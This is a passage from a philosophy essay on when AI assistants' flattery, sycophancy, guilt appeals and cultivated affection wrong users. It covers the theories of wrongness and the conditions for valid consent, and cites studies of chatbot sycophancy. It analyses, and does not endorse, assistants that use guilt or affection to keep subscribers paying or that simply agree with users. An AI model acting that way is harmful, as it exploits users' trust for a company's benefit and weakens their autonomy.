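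Flattery makes people think better of themselves or their opinions, whereas seduction makes them want something, often the seducer's company. A machine-like reply with no charm can still flatter. When Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of their replies, a warm, informal style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply took their side did. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, however, a warm manner was enough to create some attachment.

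The two can still work together, because people may grow fond of whoever admires them. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, suggests that feeling understood and validated can itself lead people to defer to a chatbot, whatever it is validating. A user who defers in this way no longer needs to be flattered about a particular belief, because she trusts the chatbot about everything.

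### Noticing and reducing sycophancy

Users seem to notice compliments more easily than agreement. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes research in which people became sceptical when a chatbot both changed its opinion to match theirs and showered them with compliments and reassurance. When it changed its opinion without the compliments, the change was much less noticeable, and many participants found the chatbot more authentic.

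People who notice that something is wrong may also blame themselves. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners worked on problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. One participant thought they had done worse with the more sycophantic chatbot because their questions were uninformed. Another thought it had offered no alternative ideas because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. People recognize sycophancy better when researchers ask them about it directly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, found a very large difference between people's ratings of chatbots designed to be high and low in sycophancy.

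Developers can reduce sycophancy by rewarding correction and penalising uncritical agreement, as Germani and Spitale recommend, but a low score on a sycophancy test isn't always a good sign. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers to match a suggestion, which was correct in half the cases. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 therefore agreed with users less often partly because it rarely changed its answers for either source.

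Instructing models not to defer to users also made them less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. In smaller open models, removing the weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less likely to revise their answers when they should. Developers who reduce sycophancy therefore need to test whether the model still accepts valid corrections.

There is often no correct answer to test social sycophancy against. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require developers to measure, before releasing a model, how often it affirms users, and that developers train for people's long-term interests instead of their immediate satisfaction. Companies have little commercial reason to do this voluntarily, since users prefer models that agree with them.

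Users can partly protect themselves by not giving the model an opinion to agree with. Someone who asks "Climate change is exaggerated, right?" is inviting the model to say yes, and Germani and Spitale want schools and other educators to teach people to ask questions that don't seek confirmation. The subscriber could ask for the best case for cancelling and for staying, without mentioning which way she leans. But this only helps people who realise that their question contains the answer they want, and Germani and Spitale think many don't.

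## When influence without falsehood is wrong, what makes it wrong?

A subscriber who keeps her plan because of a lie can complain that she was deceived. If she keeps it out of guilt or affection, without being lied to, her complaint must rest on something else. Defining manipulation as wrongful influence doesn't explain what makes it wrong. Philosophers have proposed that the wrong lies in harm, lost autonomy, disrespect, unfairness, mistakes or violated rights. They also disagree about how strongly manipulation counts against an act.

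### How wrong is manipulation?

Suppose an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to separate three views:

- **Always wrong:** The interrogator should not manipulate her, even if the bomb will kill people. Few philosophers accept this.
- **Wrong unless outweighed (pro tanto wrong):** There is always a moral reason against manipulation, but saving lives is a stronger reason. The interrogator acts rightly, though an equally effective honest method would have been better.
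- **Presumptively wrong (prima facie wrong):** We should presume that manipulation is wrong, but some circumstances cancel the presumption. If this is one of them, the interrogator has no moral reason even to prefer an honest method.

Marcia Baron combines the last two views. In her view, manipulation is presumed wrong, but some circumstances cancel that presumption, so a feint in football or a tear-jerking scene in a play isn't wrong at all. Where nothing cancels it, the manipulation is a reason against the act that other reasons can still outweigh.

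In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen rejects the presumption, holding that manipulation is "not even typically bad" and seems bad only because we think of extreme examples. Cohen argues that no single feature that would make an act wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. Every case could still be wrong for one reason or another, so Cohen also needs cases with nothing wrong in them, and finds plenty in ordinary social life. People use non-rational influence to calm someone's insecurities, smooth over awkwardness and get cooperation started, often where argument would fail or make things worse. Cohen concludes that manipulation can't be bad in itself if good human lives depend so heavily on this "social lubricant".

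Much of this dispute is about how broadly to use the word "manipulation". Someone who uses it only as a criticism will say that calming a nervous guest isn't manipulation. Even if Cohen's broader use is better, we still need to know what makes the bad cases wrong.

### Harm

Manipulation can keep people in abusive relationships or lead them into exploitative contracts. The guilt reply costs the subscriber $15 a month for a service she hardly uses.

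But suppose a budgeting assistant uses guilt to make her cancel, truthfully reminding her of everything her parents gave up to pay for her education. She cancels, saves $180 a year and is glad of the money. Many people would still think the assistant should have found another way. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* discusses similar cases between people. Cheering up a friend is usually fine, but some attempts to make a person feel better seem misguided or plainly wrong. Harm to the target makes manipulation worse, but hardly any philosopher thinks it fully explains why manipulation is wrong.

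*Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives a subtler argument from welfare. Manipulators substitute their own choice for that of the person whose life it affects, and as outsiders they are likely to know less about that life. This is a good reason to distrust well-meaning manipulators in general, but a weaker one when the outsider knows more. The budgeting assistant may have an exact record of what the subscriber watches, while she may misremember it. But she may know that she will soon spend six weeks on the sofa recovering from an operation.

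### Autonomy and Buss's challenge

Perhaps the budgeting assistant wronged her by interfering with her autonomy, her capacity to govern her own choices. This is the most common explanation, but manipulation can also protect autonomy. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner. When she is tempted to go back, Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He seems to support her autonomy, yet it would have been better to help her without manipulation. A defender of the autonomy explanation can say that Irving briefly undermines Tonya's autonomy but protects it overall, which would account for both judgments.

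Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that autonomy has relatively little to do with our obligation not to manipulate or deceive one another.

She first argues that manipulated people still choose. The guilt reply works only if the subscriber decides to keep the plan. If autonomy means making one's own choices, the company has not interfered with the subscriber's autonomy.

One reply is that autonomy requires more than making a choice. A driver with a bad map chooses every turn but still has less control over where she ends up. Similarly, a subscriber who wants to save money but keeps paying because of misplaced guilt is less able to achieve her own aims. Pressure short of coercion might also reduce her autonomy. This is a reasonable way to understand autonomy, but an innocent misprint on the map would reduce the driver's autonomy just as much as manipulation would. The loss of autonomy therefore can't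 explain by itself why only a manipulator wrongs her.

Buss also argues that autonomous people wouldn't reject all manipulation, which is everywhere in human life and often harmless and even valuable. Her main example is romantic love. Few of us would want courtship to rely entirely on argument, and people often cultivate love, perhaps necessarily, by partly manipulative means.

Defenders of autonomy can accept this and say that manipulation isn't wrong when autonomous people would agree to it. Martin and Strudler, in *Much Ado About Truth*, concede to Buss that seduction and deception are sometimes morally fine, but still think autonomy helps explain why they are wrong in other cases. This distinguishes the subscriber, who asked a question about a bill, from people on a date, who expect some charm and concealment and would often be disappointed without it. But it also makes the wrongness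 depend on whether she would accept the influence, as well as on what the influence does to her powers of choice.

### Treating reasons as levers

Manipulation can seem wrong even when it fails. Patricia Greenspan (2003) imagines a colleague who raises serious administrative matters just before your class, visibly agitated in a way that tends to spread. You realize what the colleague is doing, so you agree to nothing. Greenspan thinks you still have a complaint, because the colleague distracted you while you were deciding. You made the choice you would have made anyway, so the complaint must be about how the colleague treated you.

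Claudia Mills says a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". The manipulator will use a bad reason if it works better than a good one. This fits Kant's idea that we shouldn't treat people as mere objects. *Manipulative Actions* similarly suggests that manipulators treat their victims like machines.

The encyclopedia warns against following Kant too closely here. If respecting people meant appealing only to a coldly intellectual kind of reason, every emotional appeal would be disrespectful. The comparison with objects is also imperfect. Guilt works on the subscriber because she cares about other people and can act on that concern, whereas using a machine doesn't depend on its caring about anyone.

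Because manipulators depend on their victims' judgment, Renzo regards manipulation as a special way of using people as a means, in which the victims' own ability to deliberate and act ends up serving the manipulator. The company that sends the guilt reply, for example, uses the subscriber's decency to collect her payment.

Irving looks like a counterexample because he serves Tonya's goal and not his own. Renzo answers that Irving still imposes an end on her, that of achieving her goal. He has adopted her happiness as his end without treating her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

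This explains why well-meant manipulation can be objectionable even when it succeeds. The explanation is less convincing if Tonya had asked Irving, on the day she left, to use any trick that would keep her from going back. He would then be carrying out her plan, so it would be odd to say he had imposed it on her.

### Fair terms

According to Greenspan, when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it sets up unfair terms of social exchange. She compares it to price-fixing. A manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over another person's choice, by deception or in some other way.

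In her opening example, Tom Sawyer has to whitewash a fence and pretends to enjoy it. His friends become so keen that they pay him for a turn. They know what whitewashing a fence involves, but not that Tom has arranged the situation to get his work done, and they would probably see the offer differently if they knew.

On Greenspan's explanation, influence can be wrong even when nothing is hidden. She quotes a charity advertisement, "You can help this child, or you can turn the page", which leaves readers no comfortable way to refuse. She then asks what we would think if the advertisement could single out one reader, which a conversational assistant can come close to doing.

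This view accounts for many of the harmless cases because fair terms depend on the relationship. A teacher may feign uncritical enthusiasm for a subject, and a friend may steer our attention away from our troubles, because we allow teachers and friends to influence us in these ways. An employee with no open way to affect decisions may let the boss think an idea was the boss's own. Greenspan says a complaint about manipulation is weaker when the terms were already unfair.

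A fair share of influence is hard to define. Customers expect companies to advertise, for example, but there is no agreed limit on how much. Greenspan's comparison is most useful when one side secretly controls something that both sides would normally influence.

### Mistakes and rights

On Noggle's recent view, manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes, and it is bad because mistakes are bad. This covers the subscriber who keeps paying out of misplaced guilt. But people often experience manipulation as a violation, and mistakes don't generally feel like that. If you misread a timetable and miss your train, you have made a mistake, but nobody has wronged you. Cohen doubts that mistakes are bad in the right way to explain what is wrong with manipulation.

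Sophie Gibert proposes a more radical answer, which she calls the Reductive View: when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right of the target's. According to her own summary in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), these are rights against interference by others. They may or may not be based on our capacity for autonomous action, but they aren't rights against losing it.

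Gibert supports this with cases in which someone worsens another person's reasoning and, she thinks, does nothing wrong. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters will seem cheap. A lawyer picks a charismatic expert witness. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, hoping to provoke a reckless shot. But it is wrong to shame a man into negotiating badly by bringing up sensitive information about him. On Gibert's view, this last case must differ from the others because it infringes some right.

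Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that many of these tactics are controversial. Rugby players can be penalised for faking an injury, and judges can exclude evidence likely to mislead a jury. Even if the tactics are permissible, the conventions of games and trials may explain why. Boxing permits punches that would otherwise be assault, but this doesn't show that knocking someone out is normally acceptable. Manipulation could likewise be wrong "by default", so that it always needs special justification.

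In the case most relevant to true statements, Molly and Sue both like Tom. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only dated tall men. Tom isn't tall, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says this infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert relies on this right while denying that there is a right not to be manipulated, without giving a general theory of such rights. Gibert also has to explain why so many people complain of manipulation if manipulation is never their real complaint.

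Sunstein takes the opposite position. According to The Living Library's *Manipulation As Theft*, he thinks Kantians and those who care mainly about welfare should both accept a moral right not to be manipulated, though for different reasons.

Gibert's view has a practical advantage, because it focuses on the particular thing a company did. But it may give the subscriber little basis for objecting to the guilt reply. Nobody misled her, and a right to be left alone doesn't obviously cover an answer to her own question. She would need a right to honest advice from a company that offers to advise her. Such a right is plausible, but partly because advisers shouldn't manipulate the people they advise. If so, the right depends on the judgment that Gibert wants it to explain.

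### When the influencer is an AI system

An assistant may have no ends of its own. This makes little difference if influence is wrong because it harms people, leads them into mistakes or reduces their autonomy. It matters on Mills's and Renzo's accounts, because someone must be treating a person's reasons as tools for influencing them, or using their agency for an end. It also matters on Baron's account, which treats manipulativeness as a vice of trying to influence others too much or in the wrong ways, because a program that has no character can't have a vice.

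Greenspan's view lies between these. She allows that manipulation can be unconscious, and that it can occur through group habits nobody directs, such as faculty members announcing their votes before a secret ballot. So the terms of a conversation with an assistant could be unfair even if no person or machine intended it.

Usually, however, a company provides the assistant, and the company has ends even if the assistant doesn't. When designers choose the guilt reply because it keeps customers, Renzo's explanation applies to them directly. When training produces the reply without their intending it, they haven't intentionally interfered with anyone's reasoning, but knowingly leaving it in place is close to using their customers, and perhaps close enough for the explanation to apply. If the same reply came from a freely available model that nobody profits from or maintains, it would be hard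 to identify anyone who was using the subscriber, though she could lose just as much.

The rights Gibert describes also apply most naturally against the company, because it made the promises and holds the data. Gibert may find the affectionate reply easier to condemn than the guilt reply. It mentions the subscriber's sister by name and her bad knee, and the subscriber can object if the company uses what she confided for a purpose she never agreed to.

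The number of conversations also matters. Suppose two million subscribers ask about cancelling in a year, and the guilt reply makes 3% of them stay for one extra month. That is 60,000 people paying $15 each, or $900,000. Nobody has lost much, but the total loss is large if those people got nothing they wanted for the money. If the wrong lies in using a person's agency, the company has wronged 60,000 people, each to the same degree.

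Scale affects fairness differently, because it can make each conversation more unequal. The company can compare wordings across two million replies and keep the one that works best. The subscriber may be deciding whether to cancel for the first time, and she doesn't know which wordings the company has tried. A human salesman would also have more practice than she does, but far less than the company. Scale also affects Sunstein's argument from welfare, because one bad guess by the company about what people need could replace millions of separate judgments.

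### Which wrongs could the target waive?

Someone might agree in advance to an assistant that flatters her, nags her or makes her fond of it. Whether her agreement could remove the wrong depends on which explanation is correct. The table covers the case where her consent is valid.

| What makes the influence wrong | Could she waive it? |
|---|---|
| It infringes her rights | Usually yes |
| It gives the influencer unfair power over her choice | Yes, as far as the terms she accepted |
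| It uses her agency for an end imposed on her | Perhaps, if she has made the end and the method her own |
| It undermines her autonomy | Only in part |
| It harms her | She can accept the risk, but the harm still counts |
| It leads her into a mistake | No |
| It shows the manipulator's bad character | No |
| It harms other people | No |

Rights give the clearest case, although Gibert doubts that a general right against manipulation could work in this way. A negotiator seems to permit some manipulation by taking part, but not manipulation that uses his shameful past against him. Gibert asks how taking part could waive a right with such precise limits. Parmer answers that people often waive one right and keep others. If you let a guest into your house and he breaks down a door, you can't complain that he trespassed, but you can complain about the door. Similarly, the negotiator can't complain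 about the manipulation itself, but he can complain that it invaded his privacy.

Greenspan also thinks the limits of what a person has agreed to matter. She imagines Ulysses tied to the mast so that he can hear the sirens safely, while a disloyal crew uses the opportunity to mutiny. The crew uses the control he gave them for a purpose he didn't agree to. Similarly, a subscriber who sets an AI to be encouraging to help her exercise hasn't agreed to let it encourage her to keep paying.

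It's harder to tell whether consent removes the wrong on Renzo's explanation. If Tonya asks Irving to manipulate her, he may no longer be imposing an end on her. But a strict Kantian could say that no one can waive the respect they are owed as a person, so Tonya can't permit Irving to treat her as a mere instrument.

People can only partly waive their autonomy, because an influence they freely permit can still damage it. A person can reasonably hand over some decisions, such as by letting a friend choose the restaurant. But if months of affection from a chatbot make her unable to reconsider the arrangement, her original choice doesn't restore that ability.

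Of the objections to influence, the one that a person's consent weakens least is that the influence leads her to make mistakes. A woman may ask a chatbot for constant praise, knowing exactly what she is asking for, and then put her savings into a weak business because the praise made it look strong. She may have no right to complain about the chatbot, but she has still misjudged the business.

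## Can a person validly consent to being influenced in these ways?

Only valid consent can remove some of the wrongs of manipulation. One question is whether manipulation has invalidated the streaming subscriber's consent to another month's charge. Another is whether she can validly consent to the manipulation itself, for instance by asking an assistant to make her feel guilty whenever she skips her exercises.

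Whether someone consents to being influenced is a separate question from whether they consent to what they then agree to. A theatre audience agrees to have its feelings worked on. But if an usher asked people to sign loan agreements while they were still in tears, their consent to the play would not make their consent to the loan any more valid. Conversely, a shop may play slow music to keep people browsing without asking their permission. On some accounts this manipulates them, yet a customer who buys a coat there has plainly agreed to buy it.

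### When manipulation spoils consent to something else

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists' conditions for informed consent often rule out manipulation. The slow music example suggests that this rule needs a threshold, because otherwise hardly anybody could validly consent to anything.

Influence undermines consent only if it affected the decision. If the subscriber was unmoved by the guilt reply and kept her subscription because she wanted to watch a new crime series, she agreed to the charge as freely as anyone does, even though the company tried to manipulate her. The stakes matter too, since we want much better consent for an operation than for a $15 charge she can stop next month.

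Manipulation by a third party can also spoil consent. In the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a surgeon who knows that a patient signed the consent form only because her family threatened to cut her off. The surgeon does wrong by operating. If the surgeon didn't know about the threat, the patient's consent would be just as defective, but we would blame the surgeon less. A streaming company could likewise plead ignorance if the subscriber's brother had shamed her into keeping the plan, but it could hardly do so if its own assistant had.

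It is harder to say whether gentle framing invalidates consent, because a patient may reason well from the figure she hears. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, considers a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to a risky operation. Parmer argues that nudges can be compatible with reasoning well, but worries that their designers can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. A sensible check is whether the patient would still agree after learning how the surgeon had chosen the words. Many patients would, and their consent then seems good enough for the surgeon to proceed.

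### The conditions of valid consent

For much of its history, medicine didn't ask for consent. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, recount that ancient Hippocratic advice told physicians to conceal most things from the patient. The Nuremberg Code, a response to medical atrocities during the Second World War, helped to change this. Since the 1970s, writers on medical ethics have required capacity, adequate information and voluntary choice. Medical consent also has limits, since a patient agrees to a particular procedure within a particular period. Applied to influence, the conditions are roughly these:

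- **Competence:** She can understand the decision and make it.
- **Information:** She knows what she is agreeing to.
- **Voluntariness:** Nobody has coerced or manipulated her into agreeing.
- **Scope:** The influence stays within what she agreed to, including its purpose, and she can stop it.

The philosopher David Enoch points out in his project statement *Flawed Consent* that saying "I hereby consent" is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid consent. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, a study of consent to social robots, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will take out a whole organ.

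Taylor criticizes the information condition in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, arguing that neither ignorance nor false belief in itself makes a decision less autonomous. Even if Taylor is right, the patient in this example agreed to lose some tissue and not an organ. Information would still matter, because without it we can't tell what somebody has permitted.

The voluntariness condition applies to the moment of agreeing, so it does not rule out all consent to manipulation. Someone can freely agree to an influence that will make a later choice less free, just as a patient can competently agree to a general anaesthetic that will leave her unconscious and unable to make decisions during surgery.

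### Describing the influence in advance

Suppose the subscriber has had an operation on her bad knee and asks an AI coach to get her to do her exercises. The coach could inform her fully by saying, "At seven I'll mention that your sister has already done her stretches, because you hate falling behind her." She would then know what she was agreeing to, but at seven the remark would probably make her laugh instead of motivating her. We need experiments to find out how much disclosure weakens an influence, but where it does, a description detailed enough to inform her will also spoil the technique.

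She could agree to something more general, such as "You may compare me with other people." Patients in drug trials do this when they agree to take either the drug or a placebo without knowing which. But agreeing in general terms could allow comparisons she might never have accepted. She may be amused by a comparison with her sister, but it may be cruel to compare her with her late mother, who walked every day until she was ninety.

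A conversational system makes this harder because it devises its tactics as it goes. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) describes systems that watch how a person reacts and adjust their persuasive tactics in real time. In the sixth week, such a coach might find a tactic that neither the user nor its designers had thought of at the start, so no list she approved then could have included it.

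People generally accept that clients can consent to human coaching, even though human coaches improvise too. A client doesn't know what the coach will say, but knows what the coach is trying to achieve and roughly what a decent coach would never do. Consent to an AI coach could work the same way, by specifying a purpose and limits instead of a list of techniques.

The system then has to keep to its purpose. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) compares two AI agents that tell a person to stand up, one because the person's vital signs suggest a health risk and the other mainly because an insurer requires customers to move about. Someone who agreed to health reminders has agreed only to the first agent's. Because both agents use the same words, the user can't tell which purpose a reminder serves, and she depends on the company to tell her if the purpose changes.

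### Staying free to stop

People can usually withdraw their consent, which protects them when they agreed to something they didn't fully understand. A patient who agrees to a course of injections can decide each week whether to have the next one. Injections don't normally make patients fonder of them, but a companion chatbot may make its users fonder of it every week, so the influence they agreed to affects whether they decide to continue.

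A formal right to stop may not help much. Berzuk and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot supervised people doing menial tasks. The participants knew they could quit at any time, but the robot prodded them to continue whenever they tried. Almost half obeyed, many while protesting or thinking the robot was broken. A chatbot might have less power, since people can be more compliant with a robot in the room than with a character on a screen.

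A chatbot has a different advantage, because it may also be what carries out the request to stop. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) observes that when users ask an assistant to carry out a decision, its reply can determine whether anything happens. The paper also cites research in which users mistook some manipulative chatbot behaviour for ordinary help.

Continued use is therefore poor evidence of continuing consent. Suppose that each month 20% of the users who still have an assistant's affectionate mode on would switch it off if the affection had no effect on their decision, and that the affection reduces this to 10%. After a year, about 28% of the original users would still have the mode on, compared with 7% without that effect. About three-quarters of the remaining users would otherwise have switched it off, yet the company could say that all of them had chosen the mode every month.

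Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, add that users seldom notice this happening. Attachment forms over many conversations, and the user feels that things are going well. Someone who has gradually handed over her judgment may be entirely satisfied. Xu and colleagues conclude that outward consent is not evidence of autonomy, and that when a user's decision-making is under pressure, a system should "never treat agreement as authorization".

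A rule that nobody can ever validly consent to such influence would be too strong, because it would also stop the subscriber from authorising her exercise coach. Her agreement is much better evidence of valid consent when she gives it before the system has had a chance to shape it. Companies could therefore put the off switch outside the conversation, let permission lapse unless the user renews it, and ask about renewal on a plain page that the assistant doesn't write. These measures wouldn't undo an attachment, but the assistant wouldn't be the one asking the user to renew.

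Berzuk and colleagues draw a comparison with bars, which profit from selling drinks that weaken customers' judgment about having another. Canadian law therefore requires bars to take steps to keep customers safe, even though those customers chose to drink.

### The autonomy trap

Pistilli and Trevelin have a name for consent that works against the person who gives it. They are writing about people who let companies use their data to train AI, and they find three difficulties:

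- **The scope problem:** People can't foresee what a system will do with their data. An actor who records a voice for audiobooks can't anticipate everything that a model trained on the recordings might say.
- **The temporality problem:** People can't fully withdraw, because it is very hard to remove the influence of their data from a trained model.
- **The autonomy trap:** Consent is supposed to be an exercise of autonomy, but it can authorise systems that later limit a person's choices. For example, someone might allow a company to collect their financial history, which lending algorithms then use to restrict their access to credit or housing.

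Their conclusions are about data, so we can't assume they apply to influence. But the trap seems worse for influence, because a companion chatbot can affect whether its users mind being influenced. The lending algorithm restricts what borrowers can get but leaves them free to resent it.

However, people also limit their later choices when they sign mortgages, have children or join the army, and we don't usually say that their consent undermined itself. So the trap must involve more than a loss of options. Pistilli and Trevelin stress that people can't fully appreciate the later limits when they agree. A borrower can read what a mortgage will cost in its twentieth year, but nobody can tell the subscriber how attached she will be to an assistant by June.

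### When the earlier and the later self disagree

In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch imagines being on a diet and giving in to a fancy dessert, which goes against his deep commitments. If his son takes the dessert away, Enoch's life fits those commitments better, but he no longer has the last word. Enoch calls the value of living by one's commitments "non-alienation" and the value of having the last word "sovereignty", and regards both as parts of autonomy.

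Now suppose that Enoch had told his son the day before to take the dessert away, whatever Enoch said at the table. This is self-binding, in which people limit their own later choices in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. The decision is still Enoch's, but what he wanted yesterday conflicts with what he wants today.

Advance consent doesn't make the later choice free. In a footnote to *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020), Enoch considers people who deliberately create conditions that will later undermine their own autonomy. He calls such cases complicated, but thinks these people are still not fully autonomous at the later time. But a person can lack autonomy without having been wronged. If the subscriber asked her coach to shame her into exercising, she may have no complaint against the coach even though she acts out of shame.

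She may tell the coach at seven to leave her alone tonight. This is presumably the moment she had in mind when she asked it to nag, so another reminder seems fine. If she says that the nagging has made her miserable for a month, the coach should stop. Her misery is a new reason, which she didn't foresee when she asked for protection from her laziness. An AI system may not be able to tell the two cases apart. She could avoid this problem by setting the rule herself, such as one more reminder and then silence, or a day's delay before any change to the settings takes effect. A mistaken rule of this kind would do her little harm.

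We should be more suspicious of self-binding when it benefits the company. An app could exploit the kind of arrangement Ulysses made with his crew by inviting users to promise not to leave, then treating every attempt to leave as a temptation they wanted help resisting.

### What one user can't waive

The subscriber can consent only for herself. She can let an assistant remember her troubles, but her sister never agreed to have her own name used to sell television.

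Sycophancy is a more serious case because it can harm people who never consented to it. Someone may knowingly ask a chatbot to take their side in every quarrel. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people whose side the AI took became less willing to make amends, so the partner or colleague they quarrelled with may never get an apology.

Some effects appear only when many people use such systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that manipulative AI content could erode public trust in information systems. A million people might each consent to a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear, and the effect on public debate could harm everyone else.

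A company can't answer an objection about harm to a third party by pointing to the user's consent. Users still don't need everyone's permission. People are free to choose flattering friends and one-sided newspapers, even though these choices also affect others.

### A coach that nags on request

Despite these difficulties, the subscriber still seems able to consent to her exercise coach. She chose the goal and the methods while thinking clearly. She can see most of what the coach does, her knee will benefit, and she can delete the app. If she asks it to nag her, praise her and book a seven o'clock session by default, a stranger who objected to protect her autonomy would seem to be interfering with it.

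Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Manipulation* defends this kind of permission against critics such as Roger Crisp, who argued in 1987 that persuasive advertising overrides autonomy because most people don't want to be manipulated. Aylsworth replies that these criticisms would also condemn a hypnotist who helps Samantha stop smoking. Samantha has tried everything else, asked for hypnosis and doesn't mind how it works. It would be implausible to say that the hypnotist undermines her autonomy by using an unconscious fear.

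Aylsworth therefore judges a desire by its history, following John Christman. On Christman's account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three conditions hold:

- The person didn't resist the way the desire developed while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention.
- This lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- The reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

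In one hypothetical case, a social media site uses Maya's unconscious fears to get her to buy things she doesn't need. In another, Ricardo tells his site that he wants to read a wider range of views. When he keeps to a few partisan outlets, the site shows him advertisements that subtly suggest reading widely will make him sexier, and he starts to read more widely. Both sites manipulate their users, but Maya would reject the process if she understood it, while Ricardo might accept it.

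Aylsworth concludes that manipulating people's desires is justifiable when they accept, or would accept, both the end and the means. He says he would happily let an app manipulate him into exercising with notifications, but not with threats of violence. Buss likewise claims that autonomous people would accept some manipulation. Very little current advertising is justifiable under Aylsworth's condition, since people don't usually want new desires just so that somebody else can profit.

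Ricardo is a weaker case of consent than Samantha, because nobody asked him about the method. Aylsworth admits that Ricardo might be annoyed to learn of it. A company that relies on what its users would accept also has a financial interest in the answer, and may conclude that they would accept whatever sells.

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch argues that consent people would have given can make a moral difference. He relies on the distinction between sovereignty, or having the final say, and non-alienation, or living in line with one's deep commitments. If Ricardo would accept the method, his new reading habits may fit his deep commitments, but he still didn't have the final say. A company that can easily ask users for consent, as a chatbot can in one line, has little excuse for guessing whether they would give it.

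Asking to be nudged may also answer an objection to nudges that Enoch raises elsewhere. In his example, you know that your partner gives way more easily after a good meal, so you wait until then to suggest your favourite holiday. She has the last word and may even enjoy it more than the holiday she would have picked. Enoch thinks the nudge still cuts the connection between having the last word and living by one's commitments. But suppose she had told you to raise such things only after dinner, because she is unreasonable when hungry. The good result would then be partly her own doing, and she would seem to have no grounds for complaint.

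### Acceptance that the influence produced

Suppose that in January the subscriber would have refused a friendship with software, but by June she is fond of the assistant and glad that it won her over. In Aylsworth's view, much depends on whether her later approval counts.

The subscriber's approval can't count automatically, or the most effective manipulation would be the easiest to justify. Christman's second condition is meant to prevent this by discounting her approval if the influence stops her from reflecting. But she can reflect, and she has thought about the assistant a good deal, and fondly. Her fondness affects what she concludes, and Christman's conditions don't say how much of this effect is too much.

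Enoch looks instead at whether an injustice shaped the preference behind the consent. In one of his cases, a music lover gives up music for philosophy because someone lied to her about her prospects as a musician. If she then lets you take her instruments, her consent may lack full force, even though she means it. But the injustice has to matter in the right way. For example, someone who learns to love the piano because her kidnapper happened to keep her in a room with one can go on loving it autonomously.

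If Enoch is right, the subscriber's approval is doubtful to the extent that the company wronged her in making her fond of the assistant. But Enoch adds that the argument would be circular if this wrong were just the assault on her autonomy that it is supposed to explain, so we would need a separate wrong. For example, the company may have used what she confided about her sister and her knee for a purpose she never agreed to. If the company did nothing of the kind, and the assistant was merely pleasant, this argument gives us no reason to discount her approval.

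Pettigrew thinks the way a preference forms under unjust pressure also matters. In one example, Holt never wanted children but has one because of social penalties and a partner's insistence. Through raising the child, Holt comes to see what is valuable about being a parent, and later agrees to have another. Pettigrew regards the later consent as fully effective, because Holt came to the new preference by paying attention to the child. Other people become selfless because their families punished them for wanting anything. They had much less room for free agency in forming their preferences, so consent based on those preferences is weaker.

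Like Holt, the subscriber came to value something by spending time with it. But the assistant adjusts every day to whatever keeps her interested, which a child doesn't do for a parent. Holt learns what the child is like by paying attention to the child, whereas much of what the subscriber learns by paying attention to the assistant is what the company found she would enjoy.

She may still be able to make the attachment her own. Enoch allows that a person can do this with a preference that began badly, perhaps by understanding what was wrong with its origin and then endorsing it "with her eyes wide open". The company could tell her that training favoured affectionate replies because they reduced cancellations, give her a plainer version for a month, and then ask whether she wants the old one back. If she does, her answer deserves considerable weight. It wouldn't be conclusive, because Enoch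 also thinks the motives behind such an endorsement must not share the original defect, and she may say yes only because she misses the old version.

### Consent to each form of influence

The table shows how the conditions apply to four of the replies the subscriber might get when she asks whether to cancel, assuming she is a competent adult. It covers her consent to the influence, not to the $15 charge.

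| Reply | Information | Voluntariness | Scope | Can she consent to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion: evidence about use, cost and new programmes | Easy to give in advance | She can reject any of the reasons | An answer to her question, but not more arguments after she has decided | Yes, and asking the question is normally enough |
| Nudge: "Keep my plan" already selected | Easy to give, though it may weaken the effect | One click reverses it | A default that serves her aims | Yes, if she asks for the default |
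| Seduction: affection, and the end of the conversations | She can learn the purpose, but not how attached she will become | Her attachment affects whether she stops | Friendly conversation, but not pressure about her bill | Only provisionally, with an easy way out and regular chances to reconsider |
| Sycophancy: praise for six years of loyalty | She must know that she would get the praise anyway | Praise may lead her to trust later advice too much | Encouragement, but not advice about money | Yes to the praise, but this doesn't make it a reason to stay |

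In the original example, she had consented only to the persuasion. Her question about a subscription invited an answer, but not affection or flattery.

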